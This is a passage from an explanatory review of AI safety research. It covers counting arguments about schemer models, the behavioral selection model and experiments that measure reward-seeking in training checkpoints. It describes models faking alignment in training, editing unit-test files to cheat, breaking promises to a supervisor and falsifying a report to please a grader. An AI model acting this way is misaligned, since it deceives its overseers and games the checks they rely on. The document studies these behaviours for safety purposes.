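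The outcome depends on how fast knowledge and agreement rise. Suppose knowledge after $t$ steps is $1-e^{-t/100}$, agreement is $1-e^{-t/1000}$, and deception becomes possible once knowledge reaches 0.7. This happens at step 120, when agreement is only 0.11. If agreement rose 20 times faster, it would be 0.91 by then. No measurements of real training support one set of speeds over the other, and Mark Xu acknowledges that the example leaves out much of what would happen.

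Developers could try to improve the model's goal faster by training on cases where that goal fails. If a model should pick apples but has learned to pick round red things, they could train it on trees with red ornaments. As Mark Xu notes, a model that already understood the objective and was only pretending to share it would also do well on these cases. This training helps most before the model can deceive.

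### Can we infer probabilities from counts?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the inference from "most high-scoring models are deceptive" to "training will probably produce one". They mainly criticize a version of the argument from a report on scheming by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. In this debate, a schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power for its own ends.

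They show that the same reasoning would predict something false. Consider a network that learns to add numbers with up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. If the network trains on 992 questions, the number of ways to answer all the others is

$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008}.$$

Almost all of these get nearly every new question wrong. If we went by their number, we would expect networks to memorise their training questions and fail on everything else, but in practice networks learn to add.

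Networks can generalise badly if they are trained to. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on new data. These networks were less than 53% accurate on new data, where guessing would give 50%, while an ordinary network reached 98.5%. Many bad solutions existed close to the good one, but ordinary training avoided them.

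Critics replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or network settings that produce each behaviour, not the behaviours themselves. Many programs or settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours usually have more of them. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A rule that takes 5 bits to specify leaves 15 bits free, so 32,768 programs implement it. A less regular rule that takes 15 bits leaves 5 free, so 32 programs implement it. Counting programs therefore favours the simple rule and correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

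However, this makes the argument for deception depend on simplicity as well as numbers. Suppose the intended policy takes 10 bits to specify, and there are 1,000 possible schemers that take $k$ bits each. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, the schemers are more likely as a group only if

$$1{,}000 \times 2^{-k} > 2^{-10},$$

which means that $k$ must be below about 20. A thousandfold advantage in numbers makes up for only about ten extra bits of complexity. Whether a schemer needs more than that is hard to say. Its goal can be very simple, but it also has to work out how its training operates and why good behaviour serves its goal.

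Carlsmith replies with an analogy for reasoning when we know little about what training favours. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. That would still be reasonable if we learned that he chose golf over the cinema last week, even though the city has more cinemas than golf courses. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise on addition doesn't rule out schemers unless we can learn something from it about training that also counts against schemers.

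*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) questions whether ignorance supports any particular count. It uses Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of AI systems with harmful goals depends on whether we count goals, network settings or something else.

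One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The reply was that DNA sequences that produce legs would also be rare among those that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse, yet natural selection often produces legs. The large number of possible goals is a reason not to assume that training will find the intended one, but as with the shutdown theorems, the count alone doesn't give us a probability.

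### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen proposed the behavioral selection model to organise these arguments. It treats an AI system's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations in the network that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. The model represents this process as a graph of causes and effects. A simplified version for a coding agent is:

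**actions → tests passed and reward model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes**

Here the reward is the number of tests passed plus the reward model's score. A pattern has influence in deployment if it still affects the system's actions once people are using the system.

To predict how well a motivation will do, we ask what actions it would lead to and then follow their effects to "influence in deployment". Three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible:

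| Motivation | What it aims for | Why training can fully reinforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, which causes influence in deployment | Higher reward directly increases its influence |
| Scheming | A long-term outcome, which requires influence in deployment | It seeks reward in order to keep that influence |
| A mixture of narrower motivations | Things that cause reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | With the right balance, they lead to the same actions as seeking reward |

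Training reinforces the pursuit of some correlates of reward more than others, depending on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent is motivated to get a high number in the training log. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training reinforces the motivation. But if it can edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, editing the log brings no reinforcement.

If some tests are wrong, a policy with the motivation that the developers intended gets less than the maximum reward. Developers can fix the tests, or they can use inoculation prompting, which means changing the training instructions so that passing the faulty tests no longer violates those instructions.

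### Why priors matter

Because several motivations can earn the maximum reward, Mallen's model also needs priors, meaning anything besides reward that makes some motivations more likely than others. A simple formula, which isn't part of the model itself, shows how priors and reward combine. Let $w_i$ be the influence of motivation $i$ and $R_i$ the average reward it brings. If each of $T$ updates multiplies influence by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then

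$$\frac{w_i(T)}{w_j(T)} = \frac{w_i(0)}{w_j(0)}\,e^{\eta T(R_i-R_j)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If two motivations bring equal reward, their ratio never changes, so the starting point decides. If one brings 0.01 more, its relative influence grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\eta T = 100$ and by about 22,000 when $\eta T = 1{,}000$. Starting advantages therefore matter most when training is short or the differences in reward are small.

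Several considerations could affect the priors, and they point in different directions:

- **Earlier training:** a language model starts with tendencies it learned from human text, and may already have a clear idea of what its developers want.
- **Simplicity:** one general aim, such as reward, may take less of the network to represent than many narrow ones.
- **Numbers:** many different long-term goals could lead to scheming.
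- **Speed:** a schemer has to reason from its goal to the need for reward. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and narrow habits may need even less reasoning.
- **Disuse:** if a schemer does nothing but seek reward throughout training, its original goal may fade until only reward-seeking remains.

Training may also strengthen a general motivation whenever the agent meets a new task that none of its habits suit. Mixtures of narrow motivations therefore seem more likely if developers use only a few kinds of reward, while a wide variety of tasks would favour a more general motivation.

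### How this differs from an MDP

An MDP assigns a return to a whole policy, while the behavioral selection model tracks the policy's parts. This difference can matter for an agent that tries to influence its own training. An agent that wants to survive should earn as much reward as possible if selection acts on whole policies. But if training strengthens individual motivations, the agent might prefer to earn reward only when acting on the values it wants to keep, even if this lowers its total reward.

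The model also includes selection on factors other than return, since developers test systems and decide which ones to release. Suppose they offer a system high reward for harmful behaviour and truthfully say they will give it. A reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that developers would then retrain it, whereas a system that wanted influence in deployment would refuse. Such tests can remove reward-seekers, but they can also favour schemers that recognise what the developers are looking for.

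An MDP could include all of this if its states recorded the network's weights and the developers' decisions, but nobody could specify or solve such an MDP for a real system. The causal graph is easier to use because it leaves out the transition probabilities, but without them it can't give numerical predictions. The graph also treats training as one typical episode, so it fits poorly if early events determine what the model explores later. For instance, a model that receives a penalty for an obvious form of cheating may never try a subtler one that would succeed.

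The graph doesn't show what a reward-seeker would do after training either. Its behaviour might depend on the rewards its developers currently offer, which would make it fairly easy to control. In February 2026, Mallen asked whether reward-seekers would also respond to distant incentives, such as rewards that someone else might give much later. Suppose an agent can earn 1 by obeying its developers, but thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will eventually give it 30 for disobeying. If it counts both kinds of reward equally, disobeying has an expected value of 1.5, which is more than it would earn by obeying. If no training episode involved such an offer, agents that count distant rewards would have earned the same return as agents that ignore them.

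### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model seeks reward, researchers need situations where reward conflicts with what the developers want. Stating the conflict in a prompt often doesn't work, because models may recognise the test. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's preferences and a user's as a test, and chose the user's.

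They therefore changed models' beliefs through further training on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what a grader rewards and what someone else prefers. In one version, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a model couldn't copy an example.

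The reversal matters because a model might infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learned only that the grader liked single quotation marks, it might assume that users liked them too. An early version of the experiment lacked opposing preferences, so it could not show whom a model was trying to please.

For each pair of models, the researchers measured the rate $R$ of a behaviour and calculated

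$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ is the rate when the grader prefers the behaviour and $R_2$ the rate when the other party does. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The possible motivations predict different results:

| If the model mainly... | Expected result when the grader and developers disagree |
|---|---|
| Follows its developers' intentions | It sides with the developers, so $\Delta$ is negative |
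| Repeats narrow habits | Its behaviour hardly changes, so $\Delta$ is near 0 |
| Seeks reward for its own sake | It sides with the grader, so $\Delta$ is positive |
| Seeks reward to protect another goal | It sides with the grader while the grader can affect it, so $\Delta$ is positive |

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model's preference for the grader.

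### What happened during OpenAI's training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 variants of each checkpoint with different beliefs, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

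As reinforcement learning continued, the models increasingly favored the grader over each of the other three, while their preferences among those three changed much less. This suggests the later models hadn't just become better at acting on whatever they read in the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on average, but weak or uncertain on some sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice between honesty and completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

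| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards task completion and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when these preferences are reversed | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended strongly on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. But the documents about a grader that rewards task completion didn't make the late checkpoint much more likely to break its promise than before. The large gap arose mainly because the opposite documents made the model more honest. One explanation is that the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks.

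Narrow habits alone can't easily explain these results, since a habit of cheating on tests wouldn't determine which quotation marks a model uses. The results also count against the idea that the late checkpoint mainly followed its developers' wishes. But they come from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The extra training could also have changed the models in ways other than their beliefs, although that wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew mainly for the grader.

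### Does learning to cheat make models seek reward?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original models the same documents about coding style, which didn't mention cheating. They then measured how far a change in the grader's preference shifted the models' use of list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in Python.

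| Model | Average shift towards the grader before training that led to cheating | Average shift afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

Both models had learned something more general than how to edit test files. The effect was smaller in Kimi K2.5, which matches Redwood's impression that the model had absorbed the training less strongly. It may also have been smaller because the documents were about OpenAI, which didn't develop Kimi.

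In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to exploit rewards in the company's production training environments. They found that such training could lead to emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that the training hadn't directly rewarded. In one case, a model cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary chat.

This result is evidence that cheating doesn't always remain an isolated trick. It doesn't show that the models valued reward, because seeking reward wouldn't explain harmful behaviour that earns no reward. The difference in behaviour between coding and chat fits a mixture of motivations that depend on the situation, but a reward-seeker could also behave this way if it expected graders to reward different things in each.

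Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can reduce the harmful effects of training on cheating, though not always completely. The technique changes the instructions but not the reward for cheating, so it should make no difference if the size of the reward alone determines what a model learns. The reduction better fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what the model was computing when it earned that reward.

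Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that Claude Fable 5 internally represents tasks differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of the grader. This shows that the model used information about the grader to earn reward, but it does not show whether reward was its final goal.

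None of these experiments can distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Both would choose what the grader rewards while the grader could affect them. In principle, researchers could separate them by offering reward for behaviour that would prevent the model's release, because only the first would have a reason to accept. But the first might also refuse if it didn't believe the offer, and so might a model that follows its developers' intentions.
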